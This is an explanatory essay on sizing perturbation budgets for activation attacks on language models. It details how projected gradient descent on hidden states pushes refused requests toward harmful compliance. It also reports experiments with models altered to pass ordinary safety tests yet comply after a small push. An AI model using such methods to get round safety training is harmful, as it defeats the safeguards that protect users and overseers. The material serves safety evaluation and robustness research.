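# Perturbation budgets for adversarial attacks on language model activations

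## What is an activation attack, and why limit its size?

An activation attack tests or breaks a language model by adding a list of numbers to its internal state while it is partway through processing a request. The attack succeeds if a model that would have refused now gives the harmful answer. Most other attempts to get a dangerous answer out of a model change the text instead, by rewording the request, placing it in a story or appending odd strings of characters.

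Researchers use these attacks mainly to measure how close a model is to behaving differently, because a refusal shows only what it did on one prompt. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* that a model can refuse everything an auditor tries and still need only a small change to comply. These attacks require access to the model's internals. Developers have that access, as do outside evaluators who negotiate it and anyone who downloads an open-weight model, but customers who send text through a company's interface do not.

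People can have reason to run these tests without worrying about an attacker who can change a model's activations. Casper, Schulze and colleagues explicitly excluded such attackers in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024). They used latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal states during training, in the hope of protecting models against prompts that nobody had yet found.

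### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. The three small models in Jiang and colleagues' experiments have 26 to 36 layers, and their activations have 2,048 to 3,072 entries.

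Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a second part, which processes each token's vector separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. The result at any depth is the token's original vector plus every update so far, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Later layers get their information from this sum, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless another layer removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

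Each layer of the model adds a vector to the hidden state, and an attacker does the same by adding a perturbation δ. If the hidden state is h and the next layer adds an update u(h), the result is normally h + u(h). With the attack, it becomes h + δ + u(h + δ). The perturbation is carried forward in the sum and also changes the updates that later layers compute.

### One refused request, run twice

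A developer may train a model to refuse requests for dangerous instructions. Without an attack, the model's layers process such a request, and at the last token of the prompt the model gives most of the probability to the opening of a refusal. Once it has written that opening, it continues the reply from there.

The second run uses the same prompt and weights and is identical to the first up to the attacked layer. There the attacker adds δ to the activations. The remaining layers process the changed activations, which shifts the probabilities for the next token. If an opening that agrees to the request, such as "Sure, here is", is now more likely than the refusal, the model writes it and continues from there.

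Attacks differ in where they perturb the activations. Jiang and colleagues' optimised attack uses a separate δ for every token of the prompt. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, also perturb only the prompt, but at several layers. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, add a perturbation before each new token of the reply, so the effects accumulate as the text grows. A reported perturbation size can therefore refer to one perturbation or to hundreds.

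Most directions in a space of thousands of dimensions do little for the attacker, who has to search for a good one. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which became the standard attack on image classifiers after *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) studied it. The attacker starts with a δ of zero or a small random one, runs the rest of the model, and measures the probability of the affirmative opening. The attacker then computes the gradient, the direction of change in δ that raises this probability fastest, and takes a small step that way. If the step makes δ larger than the rules allow, the attacker pulls it back to the edge of the permitted region, which is the "projected" part. The attacker then repeats the process from the new δ. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) attributes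 PGD's strength over older one-step methods to this repetition and to random starting points. Ten to sixteen rounds were enough for Jiang and colleagues.

The affirmative opening doesn't guarantee the reply the attacker wants, because a model can begin with "Sure" and then give a warning or nonsense. Sheshadri and colleagues instead target a complete harmful reply. This brings the search closer to the attacker's goal, but someone has to supply such replies.

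### Who decides that the reply is harmful?

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that no exhaustive list of phrases can define a successful attack, because success depends on meaning. Researchers therefore give each request and reply to a judge, usually a second language model or a purpose-built classifier. The harmful compliance rate, which most papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that the attacked model answers harmfully, according to the judge.

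Judges make many mistakes. Gu and colleagues compared three judges with human labels on 100 replies, and the best agreed with the humans 79% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much larger audit of 6,642 replies. People labelled each reply on a five-level scale from explicit refusal to full compliance, with level three and above counted as harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four common judges did little better than chance. Judges probably do better on an average reply, because the audit included only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged, which excluded the easy refusals. The audit also covered only attacks on prompts and left attacks on activations to future work.

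I would not expect activation attacks to fare better, though.

Large perturbations distort text, and distorted text is one of the things that caused the judges' errors. After checking by hand, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the "successes" their judge reported for prompt attacks might be false. The error may also change with perturbation size, so even comparing two sizes under one judge requires reading some of the replies.

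### What an unlimited perturbation would measure

Nothing so far restricts δ, and without a limit, a successful attack shows very little. Let h be the hidden state on the way to a refusal, and let h* be a state from which the model would comply. An attacker with no limit can set δ = h* − h, which replaces h with h*. If the model then complies, the attacker has learned that the later layers can produce a harmful answer from h*, but not how close h was to h*.

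Jiang and colleagues deliberately made this kind of replacement. They first fine-tuned versions of three safety-trained models to refuse in ordinary use but comply after a small, fixed push. They then copied hidden states from the fine-tuned models into the originals, whose weights they left unchanged. The imported states raised the originals' compliance with harmful prompts to 17%, 55% and 43%, from 0%, 2% and 13% when the originals received their own states back.

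Overwriting also happens gradually. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the average cosine between the resulting state and the direction of the push (1 means they point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular). For pushes along a single direction, the cosine was 0.43 when the push was 0.31 times as long as the original state, 0.74 at 0.92 times, and 0.90 at 1.84 times, where the resulting state consisted mostly of the push.

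Gu and colleagues' experiment shows how much this matters when interpreting a reported number. They added random noise as long as the hidden state itself, though their abstract calls such shifts "minor". They had rescaled the noise so that its entries had the same mean and spread as the state's, and a vector's length depends only on the number of its entries, their mean and their spread. A random direction in so many dimensions is also nearly perpendicular to the state, so adding the noise turned the state by roughly 45 degrees.

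With this noise, two safety-trained models of seven and eight billion parameters gave harmful answers to 89% and 96% of the prompts, counting a prompt if the attack worked at any one of 28 or 32 layers. At the most vulnerable layer, the rates were 45% and 41%, still high for unoptimised noise. Jiang and colleagues also tried random perturbations, at 6% of the typical length of an activation, and compliance stayed at or below 12%. The comparison is rough because the models, judges and procedures differ, but the size of the perturbations is the most likely explanation for the lower rate.

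A budget, written ε, is the largest size that a perturbation may have, under a stated measure of size such as its length. It makes the result of an attack informative. Under the same 6% budget, PGD drew harmful answers from Jiang and colleagues' original models on 3%, 9% and 48% of prompts, and from the altered versions on 54%, 86% and 82%. The altered models had passed the ordinary safety tests as well as the originals had. With no limit on δ, the attack could probably have broken all six, and the difference would have disappeared. (Unlimited attacks do have a use, as a check that the attack works at all.)

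### The anchor that images have and hidden states lack

The idea of a budget comes from research on image classifiers, where an attacker might, for example, change a picture of a panda very slightly so that the classifier labels it as another animal. The two pictures can look identical to a person, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) notes. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) chose a budget of .007 for their panda because it matches the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A classifier's answer shouldn't change because of differences finer than its data can hold. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) states its budgets in pixel values, which range from 0 to 255.

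These numbers are based on human perception. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (2023) describes the usual size limit as a proxy for what people see, with ε as the largest change that still counts as imperceptible. The proxy is imperfect, and *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) replaces pixel distance with a neural network's estimate of how different two pictures look. But people can settle a dispute about an image budget by looking at the pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues defended a far larger budget for handwritten digits, a quarter of the full range from black to white, because people could still read the digits easily. A classifier that labelled an altered 3 as a 7 was therefore wrong.

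No observer can inspect a perturbed hidden state h + δ and confirm that it still represents the same dangerous request, rather than a harmless one or nothing in particular. Casper and colleagues add that some hidden states cannot arise from any real input, so a perturbation may put the model in a state that no prompt could produce. To guard against this, they clipped the perturbed activations to the range they had observed in unperturbed ones. Clipping keeps each entry within ordinary values, but the combination of entries may still be unusual.

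Hidden states also lack a fixed scale, so the same raw budget can have little effect on one model and severely disrupt another. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks against perturbations of the hidden layers in 2014, networks with no upper bound on their activations developed very large ones, which made the same perturbation relatively small. In Gu and colleagues' tests, noise without the rescaling step hardly affected the fluency of two Qwen models, but it made the replies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct incoherent. The perplexity of those replies, a measure of how improbable a text is, rose from about 900 to more than 620,000.

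Lecture notes from MIT advise thinking carefully about the problem before choosing which perturbations to permit. For activations, there has been little to guide that choice. Casper and colleagues observed that pixels share a common scale while neurons may not, and tried a distance measure that corrects for this, but found no clear difference in results. They list as limitations of their work that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret and that it is hard to "select it in a principled way".

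Later work has mostly worked around this difficulty. Sheshadri and colleagues chose their budgets by trying a range of values. *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector* (2024) notes that attackers using earlier methods struggle to guess the right magnitude for a new model or layer, and lets them specify target probabilities instead. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) sets a training budget on one model and uses the same value for other model families. In its sensitivity test, the exact value mattered little within the useful range, which is reassuring for training. But an auditor still couldn't tell from this result whether a perturbation of that size would slightly change an activation or effectively replace it in a model whose activations are ten times longer.

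## How is the size of a perturbation measured?

Two attacks with the same budget of ε = 0.1 can differ several-hundredfold in how far they may move a model's activations. The allowed movement depends on the norm (the rule for measuring a vector's size), on how many tokens and layers the attacker may change, and, when the budget is a percentage, on the reference value it is a percentage of. Comparing published budgets therefore requires converting them first, which takes only a little algebra.

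### Two norms

Let δ be the perturbation of one token's activation at one layer, with entries δ₁ to δ_d. The usual norms are:

- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²), the ordinary length of the vector
- L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δ_j|, its largest absolute entry

The vector (3, −4, 0) has an L2 norm of 5 and an L-infinity norm of 4. A budget of ε means that the perturbation δ must satisfy ‖δ‖ ≤ ε under the chosen norm. The permitted perturbations fill a ball of radius ε under L2 and a cube with sides of length 2ε under L-infinity, although people call both shapes balls.

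An L2 budget is shared across all entries. With ε = 1 and 3,072 entries, the attacker can change a single entry by 1, every entry by about 0.018, or anything in between. An L-infinity budget limits each entry separately, so the attacker can't make a big change to a few important entries. But the attacker has no reason to leave any entry alone, because changing one doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

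Whether an L2 or L-infinity budget of the same size ε helps the attacker more depends on the gradient g, whose entries give the effect of a small change in each entry of the perturbation δ. For small perturbations, an attacker can gain at most ε‖g‖₂ under L2 and ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|) under L-infinity. These gains are equal if only one entry of g is nonzero, but the L-infinity gain is √d times as large if all entries have the same nonzero magnitude.

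### The update and the projection

Projected gradient descent needs a different step and projection for each norm. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (Goodwin, Brown and Helus, 2020) gives both for image classifiers, and the same formulas work on hidden states. Let g be the gradient of the log-probability of the reply the attacker wants, and α the step size.

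For an L2 budget:

1. Step: δ′ = δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂
2. Project: if ‖δ′‖₂ > ε, replace δ′ with ε · δ′ / ‖δ′‖₂. Otherwise keep it.

For an L-infinity budget:

1. Step: δ′ = δ + α · sign(g), which moves every entry with a nonzero gradient by exactly α, up or down
2. Project: clip each entry to the range from −ε to ε.

Suppose a step ends at (3, −4, 0) and ε is 1. The L2 projection gives (0.6, −0.8, 0), which points in the same direction but has length 1. Clipping gives (1, −1, 0), which points in a slightly different direction because clipping shrinks the larger entry by a larger factor.

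The step size α affects comparisons between budgets. Ten steps of 0.01 can't move any entry by more than 0.1, so raising ε above 0.1 would change nothing, and the attack would seem to stop benefiting from a larger budget. Setting α in proportion to ε avoids this. In the multi-step attacks of Goodwin and colleagues, the steps add up to 2.5ε. Jiang and colleagues reach the same total in their L-infinity attack, with ten steps of ε/4.

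The step and the budget can also use different norms. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) perturbs token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. It describes a sign step but measures the budget in L2. This is legitimate, but a sign step of size α in d dimensions has an L2 length of α√d, which is much longer than α.

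### Converting L-infinity into L2

If no entry of δ exceeds ε in absolute value, then each squared entry is at most ε², and

‖δ‖₂² = δ₁² + … + δ_d² ≤ dε², so ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε√d.

If no entry of a d-dimensional perturbation δ exceeds ε in absolute value, then ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε√d. The two sides are equal when every entry is +ε or −ε, which happens at the corners of the L-infinity ball. No entry can be larger in absolute value than the length of the whole vector, so ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂. The L-infinity ball of radius ε therefore contains the L2 ball of radius ε and fits inside the L2 ball of radius ε√d.

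Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models that Jiang and colleagues attacked, has d = 3,072. Since √3,072 is about 55, an L-infinity budget of 0.01 permits a perturbation of length up to 0.55. The factor √d is 48 for their Gemma model (d = 2,304) and about 45 for their Qwen model (d = 2,048). Because this factor grows with the width of the model, the same L-infinity ε permits longer perturbations in wider models.

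Attacks can reach this upper limit. A sign step from δ = 0 moves along a diagonal of the cube, so four steps of ε/4 with the same signs end at a corner.

Jiang and colleagues compare their L-infinity attack with a random control that has the same budget but may be shorter. Each entry of the control is drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, so its average square is ε²/3. This gives the control an L2 length of about ε√(d/3), or 32ε when d is 3,072. The optimised perturbation can be up to 55ε long, so some of the attack's advantage could come from being up to 1.7 times as long as the control. Their separate L2 attack avoids this problem because its control has the same length as the attack.

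### Counting tokens

So far δ has covered one token, but most attacks change every token of the prompt. Xhonneux and colleagues state that each token's perturbation must stay within ε. If an attacker perturbs each of n tokens by the full L2 limit r, the squared lengths add up to nr², so the perturbation of the whole prompt has length r√n. For a prompt of 100 tokens, this is 10r.

No single conversion makes a whole-prompt limit equivalent to a per-token limit. Setting R = 10r would permit the same total length, but it would also let the attacker apply the whole perturbation to one token, moving it ten times as far as the per-token limit allows. This could matter a lot if the model's refusal depends mainly on a few positions, such as the last token of the prompt.

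Papers don't always make clear whether they limit the perturbation of the whole prompt or of each token. Sheshadri and colleagues write their constraint as ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε, where i numbers the training example. Taken literally, this limits the perturbation of the whole prompt, but it could also be shorthand for a limit on each token. For a 100-token prompt, a per-token limit would allow a total L2 norm up to ten times larger.

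Under L-infinity, limiting each token to ε is the same as limiting the whole prompt to ε, because both require every entry to be within ε. The perturbation's total L2 length can still grow with the prompt, up to ε√(nd). This affects the score that Jiang and colleagues use to summarise vulnerability, which divides the loss of harmlessness by (almost exactly) log(1 + ‖δ‖₂), where ‖δ‖₂ is the length over the whole prompt. If a prompt becomes four times as long, ‖δ‖₂ can double, say from 10 to 20, and the same harmful change in behaviour then scores about 21% lower. This effect mostly cancels when two models are compared on the same prompts, but remains when scores from short and long prompts are compared.

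Two attacks with the same limit on the length of each token's perturbation can still differ in how much freedom the attacker has. An attacker who must add one shared vector to all 100 tokens chooses 3,072 numbers, while an attacker who can add a separate vector to each token chooses 307,200.

### Counting layers

The same square-root rule applies if an attacker perturbs m layers, each with an L2 limit of r. The perturbations of one token, stacked into one long vector, have an L2 length of up to r√m.

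But the residual stream adds the perturbations together instead of stacking them. If all m of them point the same way, and the layers in between do nothing to cancel them, their sum has length mr by the last attacked layer. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit. With equal limits, the stacked length is at most 2r, while the accumulated push in the residual stream can reach 4r. (The true figure depends on how the intermediate layers react, and they can amplify the push as well as dampen it.)

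They found that attacking several layers usually worked better than attacking one. Because they tuned the limits, the larger total budget may not explain the result. Comparing one layer with four at the same r would change both the number of layers and the total budget.

The table gives the longest perturbation that each kind of limit permits, counting all attacked tokens and layers as one vector. The last column uses 3,072 entries, 100 tokens and four layers.

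| Limit | Longest permitted perturbation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L2 ≤ r, one token | r | r |
| L2 ≤ r, each of n tokens | r√n | 10r |
| L2 ≤ r, each of n tokens at m layers | r√(nm) | 20r |
| L-infinity ≤ ε, one token | ε√d | 55ε |
| L-infinity ≤ ε, n tokens | ε√(nd) | 554ε |

### A percentage of the largest entry

Because hidden states have no fixed scale, researchers often state ε as a fraction of something they have measured in the model. For their L-infinity attack, Jiang and colleagues set

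ε = p × (largest absolute entry over all tokens of the prompt at that layer),

with p equal to 0.0005, 0.001 or 0.005. These values look very cautious, since even the largest is half a percent. However, the maximum is a fragile reference value, because a single unusual entry anywhere in the prompt determines it.

For example, if a layer has 3,072 entries per token and an ordinary token's entries have a root mean square of 1, the token's length is about 55. If the largest entry in the prompt is 5, then p = 0.001 gives ε = 0.005. The longest permitted perturbation then has a length of 0.28, or 0.5% of the token's length.

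If one entry of the first token is changed to 500 and everything else stays the same, the same p gives ε = 0.5. Although the nominal budget is still 0.1%, every entry of every token may move by half its typical size, and the longest permitted perturbation is about 28, which is 50% of an ordinary token's length.

Let p be the nominal percentage, d the dimension, M the largest entry, and s the typical size of an ordinary token's entries. The attacker may add a perturbation of length up to pM√d to a token of length s√d. The dimension cancels, so the perturbation can be up to pM/s of the token's length. This is M/s times the nominal percentage, which is modest only when the largest entry isn't much larger than a typical one.

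### How large the outliers are

It is usually much larger in real models. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a few very large entries in the hidden states of many models. They call an entry massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median entry of its hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of some 40,000 entries in a hidden state were massive, and they occurred at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

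Under the maximum rule, if the largest entry is 1,000 times the median, then p = 0.001 makes ε equal to the median, and the attacker may change every entry by that much. If ordinary entries roughly follow a bell curve, this permits a perturbation about two thirds as long as an ordinary token's activation vector. At p = 0.005, the perturbation could be more than three times as long as that vector.

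*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 newer open checkpoints on the same 5,000 texts. The largest entries span nearly four orders of magnitude among models with similar parameter counts. In the next table, the figures for LLaMA2-7B come from Sun and colleagues and the rest come from Chen and colleagues. The third column gives the size that only one entry in ten exceeds, as a rough guide to how large ordinary entries get.

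| Model | Largest entry | One in ten exceeds | 0.1% of largest | Ratio of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,992 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,656 | 6.1 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 1.4 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 1.3 | 17.7 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 167 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 317 | 696 | 2.2 |

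A ratio above 1 means that a "0.1%" budget lets the attacker change every entry by more than the size of 90% of entries. The ratio differs about fiftyfold between Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B, even though the models are similar in size, so the same p allows a much larger perturbation relative to most entries on one model than on the other.

These maxima come from long texts, and a short prompt could contain no outlier. But I doubt the rule works for short prompts either, since outliers are most common at the first token, which every prompt has. The values also vary little between texts. Across 100 sequences, Sun and colleagues found that the largest entry of LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

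The models that Jiang and colleagues attacked probably have the same problem. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports massive entries in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same definition. The evidence for Qwen 2.5 3B is indirect and comes from the 1.5B and 7B versions, in which Chen and colleagues measured maxima of 7,968 and 13,248. Many of these measurements come from base models, but instruction tuning seems to matter little, as it left the peaks in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 almost unchanged. The formula takes the maximum over all prompt tokens, including the first, so an outlier most likely set ε at many of the layers that Jiang and colleagues tested.

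The reference value also changes with depth. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) shows that one or two early blocks create the outliers, which persist through later blocks until a few blocks near the end cancel them. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) places the jump in outlier size at the second transformer block of LLaMA-3.2-1B. With p fixed, ε rises abruptly at the jump and falls again near the output, even if ordinary entries change little. A plot of attack success against depth would then partly reflect this change in the budget. Comparing two models at the same layer is safer, provided their outliers are similar.

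### Can one simply leave the outliers out?

Engineers who compress models have a closely related problem. They often choose one scale for a whole block of numbers, large enough to cover the largest. Chen and colleagues note that a few extreme entries then waste most of the available precision on values that rarely occur. Engineers often cannot remove these entries. When Owen and colleagues set them to zero in Llama 3.2 3B, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7 to more than 18,000. Replacing them with their average values changed nothing, which suggests that the model uses them as constants.

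An auditor can still exclude them when calculating ε. Dropping the first token is the easiest way, but it may not be enough. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that in GPT2-Medium the same few coordinates are unusually large at every position, with the most extreme values at the first token. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds massive entries in every token of Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models. These findings conflict with the view that only a few tokens are affected. The number may depend on the model and on how strictly one defines an outlier.

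If every token does carry an outlier, comparing lengths can also make a perturbation seem smaller than it is. A token with an entry of size M has length at least M, so the maximum rule never permits a perturbation longer than p√d times the token's length, or 5.5% of it for p = 0.001 and d = 3,072. But nearly all of the token's length may come from one or two constant entries, while the attacker can change each of the other 3,070 by more than its own size.

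Outliers weaken other safeguards in the same way. Casper and colleagues used one clipping range for all neurons in a batch, and one of their models was the chat version of LLaMA2-7B. In the base version, the two largest outliers average about 2,557 and −1,507. If a batch contains outliers like these, clipping to that range would hardly restrict ordinary entries, which typically have values below 1.

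## How large is a budget next to the activations themselves?

Hidden states have no fixed scale, so an L2 budget of 6 may let an attacker change one model's activations only slightly but largely overwrite another's. Most current models normalize each activation before passing it to a layer, so a developer could multiply the token embeddings and every layer's update by ten without changing the model's replies. The activations would then be ten times as long, and a perturbation of length 6 would have only the effect that one of length 0.6 had in the original model.

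Dividing by a typical length solves this problem. If N is the typical L2 length of an activation at the attacked layer, the relative budget is

r = ε / N.

A relative budget of 0.06 permits a perturbation up to 6% as long as a typical activation, in both the original model and the rescaled one. An L-infinity budget of ε permits a perturbation of length up to ε√d, where d is the activation width. If a typical activation has length N, the relative budget is r = ε√d / N. If s is the root mean square of that activation's entries, then N = s√d, so r = ε / s, which doesn't depend on the width.

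### How much lengths differ between models

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compare several defences, including latent adversarial training. They state a single L2 radius, 6.0, for four models from three families, and apply it at the token embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24.

The entry sizes that Chen and colleagues measured give a rough idea of what 6.0 means in different models. If ordinary entries follow a bell curve, the size that one entry in ten exceeds is 1.645 times the root mean square. Dividing by 1.645 and multiplying by √d then gives an estimated length. (The entry size for LLaMA2-7B comes from Sun and colleagues.)

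| Model | Entries per activation | One in ten exceeds | Estimated length | 6.0 as a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4,096 | 0.6 | 23 | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 1.4 | 51 | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 1.3 | 51 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 2.3 | 67 | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 6.1 | 222 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 317 | 14,100 | 0.04% |

These estimates cover ordinary tokens, exclude the outliers, and ignore differences between layers. They are probably a little low. In LLaMA2-7B, the size that one entry in ten exceeds is three times the median, compared with 2.4 times in a normal distribution, so large entries are more common than the calculation assumes. But this error is tiny compared with the spread in the table, where the longest activations are about 600 times as long as the shortest.

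Assogba and colleagues trained three of the models in the table. The fourth is Llama 3.1 8B, whose mean activation length can be estimated indirectly. In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added a vector of length 11.2 at layer 20 of a reasoning model built on Llama 3.1 8B, to make it refuse harmful requests. They then capped the same kind of edit in two other models at 55% of the mean activation length, to match the scale they had seen in the 8B model. That implies a mean length of about 20 for the 8B model, so a radius of 6.0 would be roughly 30% of it. Relative to activation length, the same radius thus seems to have been about ten times as large for Llama 3.1 8B as for Gemma 2 9B.

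### One radius at an early and a late layer

Activations usually get longer with depth, since each layer adds its updates to a running sum. If an update u is perpendicular to the activation h, the squared lengths add:

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖u‖².

Suppose each layer adds two updates of length 5, all perpendicular to one another, and the token embedding is short enough to ignore. After layer 2, the activation is the sum of four updates and has length 5√4 = 10. After layer 32, it is the sum of 64 updates and has length 5√64 = 40. A perturbation of length 6 is therefore 60% of the activation's length after layer 2 and 15% after layer 32.

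Real models don't follow this pattern exactly. Later updates are often longer than earlier ones, which makes the growth steeper, and an update that points against the activation shortens it. Still, if an attack uses the same absolute budget at every layer, that budget will usually be much larger relative to the activations at early layers. If the attack succeeds mostly at those layers, it may be only because the activations there are short.

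The vulnerability score of Jiang and colleagues has a similar problem because it divides by roughly log(1 + ‖δ‖₂). Suppose the same relative budget gives a total perturbation length of 0.5 at the embeddings and 25 at a middle layer. For the same loss of harmlessness, the score is eight times as high at the embeddings. Their scores do peak at the embedding layer, but they treat those peaks as an artefact and compare models at the middle layer instead. Short embeddings probably explain part of the peaks, though the attack may also behave differently at that layer for other reasons.

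### What a fraction means as an angle

The rescaling step before each layer gives the relative budget a geometric meaning. In many current models this step is RMS normalisation, which turns an activation h into

g ⊙ h / (‖h‖₂ / √d),

where g is a list of learned multipliers, one per entry, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Doubling h leaves the result unchanged. (An older variant, layer normalisation, first subtracts the average of the entries.) The attention part and the part after it therefore read only the direction of the activation, so what a perturbation changes for them is the angle.

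A perturbation whose length is a fraction r of the activation's length can turn the activation by at most arcsin r. If the activation has length 1, the attacker can move its tip anywhere within a ball of radius r. The angle is largest when the new activation is tangent to this ball, and therefore at right angles to the perturbation. The old activation, the new one and the perturbation then form a right-angled triangle with hypotenuse 1, in which the side opposite the angle has length r.

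A perturbation with r times the activation's norm can rotate the activation by at most 3.4 degrees at r = 0.06, 13.9 degrees at r = 0.24, and 33 degrees at r = 0.55. Once r exceeds 1, the attacker can point the activation in any direction, so a budget near 1 is almost no limit.

A random perturbation turns the activation almost as far. In thousands of dimensions, the perturbation is nearly perpendicular to h, so the angle is close to arctan r, which is also 3.4 degrees at r = 0.06. The optimised attack's advantage at small budgets therefore comes from the direction in which it turns the activation. At 6%, Jiang and colleagues' optimised attack succeeded on more than half of the prompts against each of their altered models, while random perturbations of the same length succeeded on at most 12%.

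Any part of a perturbation that points along h changes the activation's length, and the next normalisation removes that change from the next layer's input. The longer activation stays in the residual stream, however, so each later update changes its direction slightly less. This effect is small for a 6% perturbation.

### Whose length is typical?

The definition of r does not specify how to calculate N. An auditor can take the mean or the median, over all tokens or only the last, and can include or exclude the first token. These choices matter little for most tokens, but the first token often has the outliers that make maximum-based budgets unreliable, and these can also distort a mean.

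In LLaMA2-7B, an ordinary activation has an estimated length of 23, while the largest entry averages 2,557. Suppose the first token of a 100-token prompt has length 2,600 and the other 99 have length 23. The mean length is then 49, and a budget of 6% of the mean permits a perturbation of length 2.9, which is 13% of an ordinary activation. If the prompt has only 20 tokens, the mean rises to 152 and the same 6% budget permits a perturbation 40% as long as an ordinary activation, although the median length is 23 in both cases.

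Jiang and colleagues define their reference as the original model's mean activation length per token at the attacked layer. If that mean includes the first token, their budget of 6% may be noticeably more than 6% of an ordinary token's activation length. This would not undermine their comparison between original and altered models, because the attacker gets the same absolute budget, based on the original's mean, in both. But anyone who reused the 6% with a mean that left out the first token might get a noticeably smaller budget.

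Another option is to give each token its own budget, r times the length of its activation, so that every activation can turn by the same angle. This works well for ordinary tokens. But if the first token's activation has length 2,600, a 6% budget is 156, which is nearly seven times the length of an ordinary activation and probably enough to overwrite everything in that token except its outliers. An auditor who sets budgets this way should probably leave the first token unperturbed.

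Using only the last prompt token makes sense if the attack perturbs only that token, or if its effect there matters most. The model predicts the start of its reply from this position. Jiang and colleagues compute their steering direction at this token, by subtracting the original model's average activation from that of a harmful version, but they set the scale using the mean over tokens. If activations at the last token have a larger or smaller norm than average, the perturbation there is a different fraction of the activation than the stated one.

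Zhang and colleagues avoid the mismatch by dividing by the mean activation length at the same position they edit, the third token of the model's reasoning. They take this mean over 340 recorded reasoning traces.

For an attack on the whole prompt, the median over all tokens except the first is the safest of these choices. It describes an ordinary token, and one outlier can't move it much. Publishing N along with r would let others recover the absolute budget and recalculate the fraction with a different reference.

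### How published work states its budgets

Some published budgets are absolute and others are relative, and even the relative ones use different references. The table converts them where possible. The angles are upper limits for an activation of typical length, and the figures for Assogba and colleagues use the estimates above.

| Work | Where it perturbs | Stated budget | Fraction of typical length | Largest turn |
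|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues | Token embeddings | 0.05 to 0.1 of average embedding magnitude | 5% to 10% | 2.9° to 5.7° |
| Jiang and colleagues, L2 attack | One middle layer | 0.06 of mean length | 6% | 3.4° |
| Jiang and colleagues, steering | One layer at a time | 0.03 to 0.24 of mean length | 3% to 24% | 1.7° to 13.9° |
| Jiang and colleagues, L-infinity attack | One layer at a time | 0.0005 to 0.005 of largest entry | Depends on outliers | Depends on outliers |
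| Zhang and colleagues, defensive edit | One token at one layer | At most 0.55 of mean length | Up to 55% | 33° |
| Assogba and colleagues, training | Embeddings and three layers | L2 radius of 6.0 | About 3% to 30%, depending on the model | About 2° to 17° |

Xhonneux and colleagues used fractions of 0.1 for Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, 0.075 for Zephyr-7B, and 0.05 for Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B. The conversion assumes that "magnitude" means L2 length. Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B come from the same base model, so their embeddings are probably very similar, yet Zephyr-7B's budget is 1.5 times Mistral-7B's. The fractions are therefore better read as training settings that worked than as a measured property of each model.

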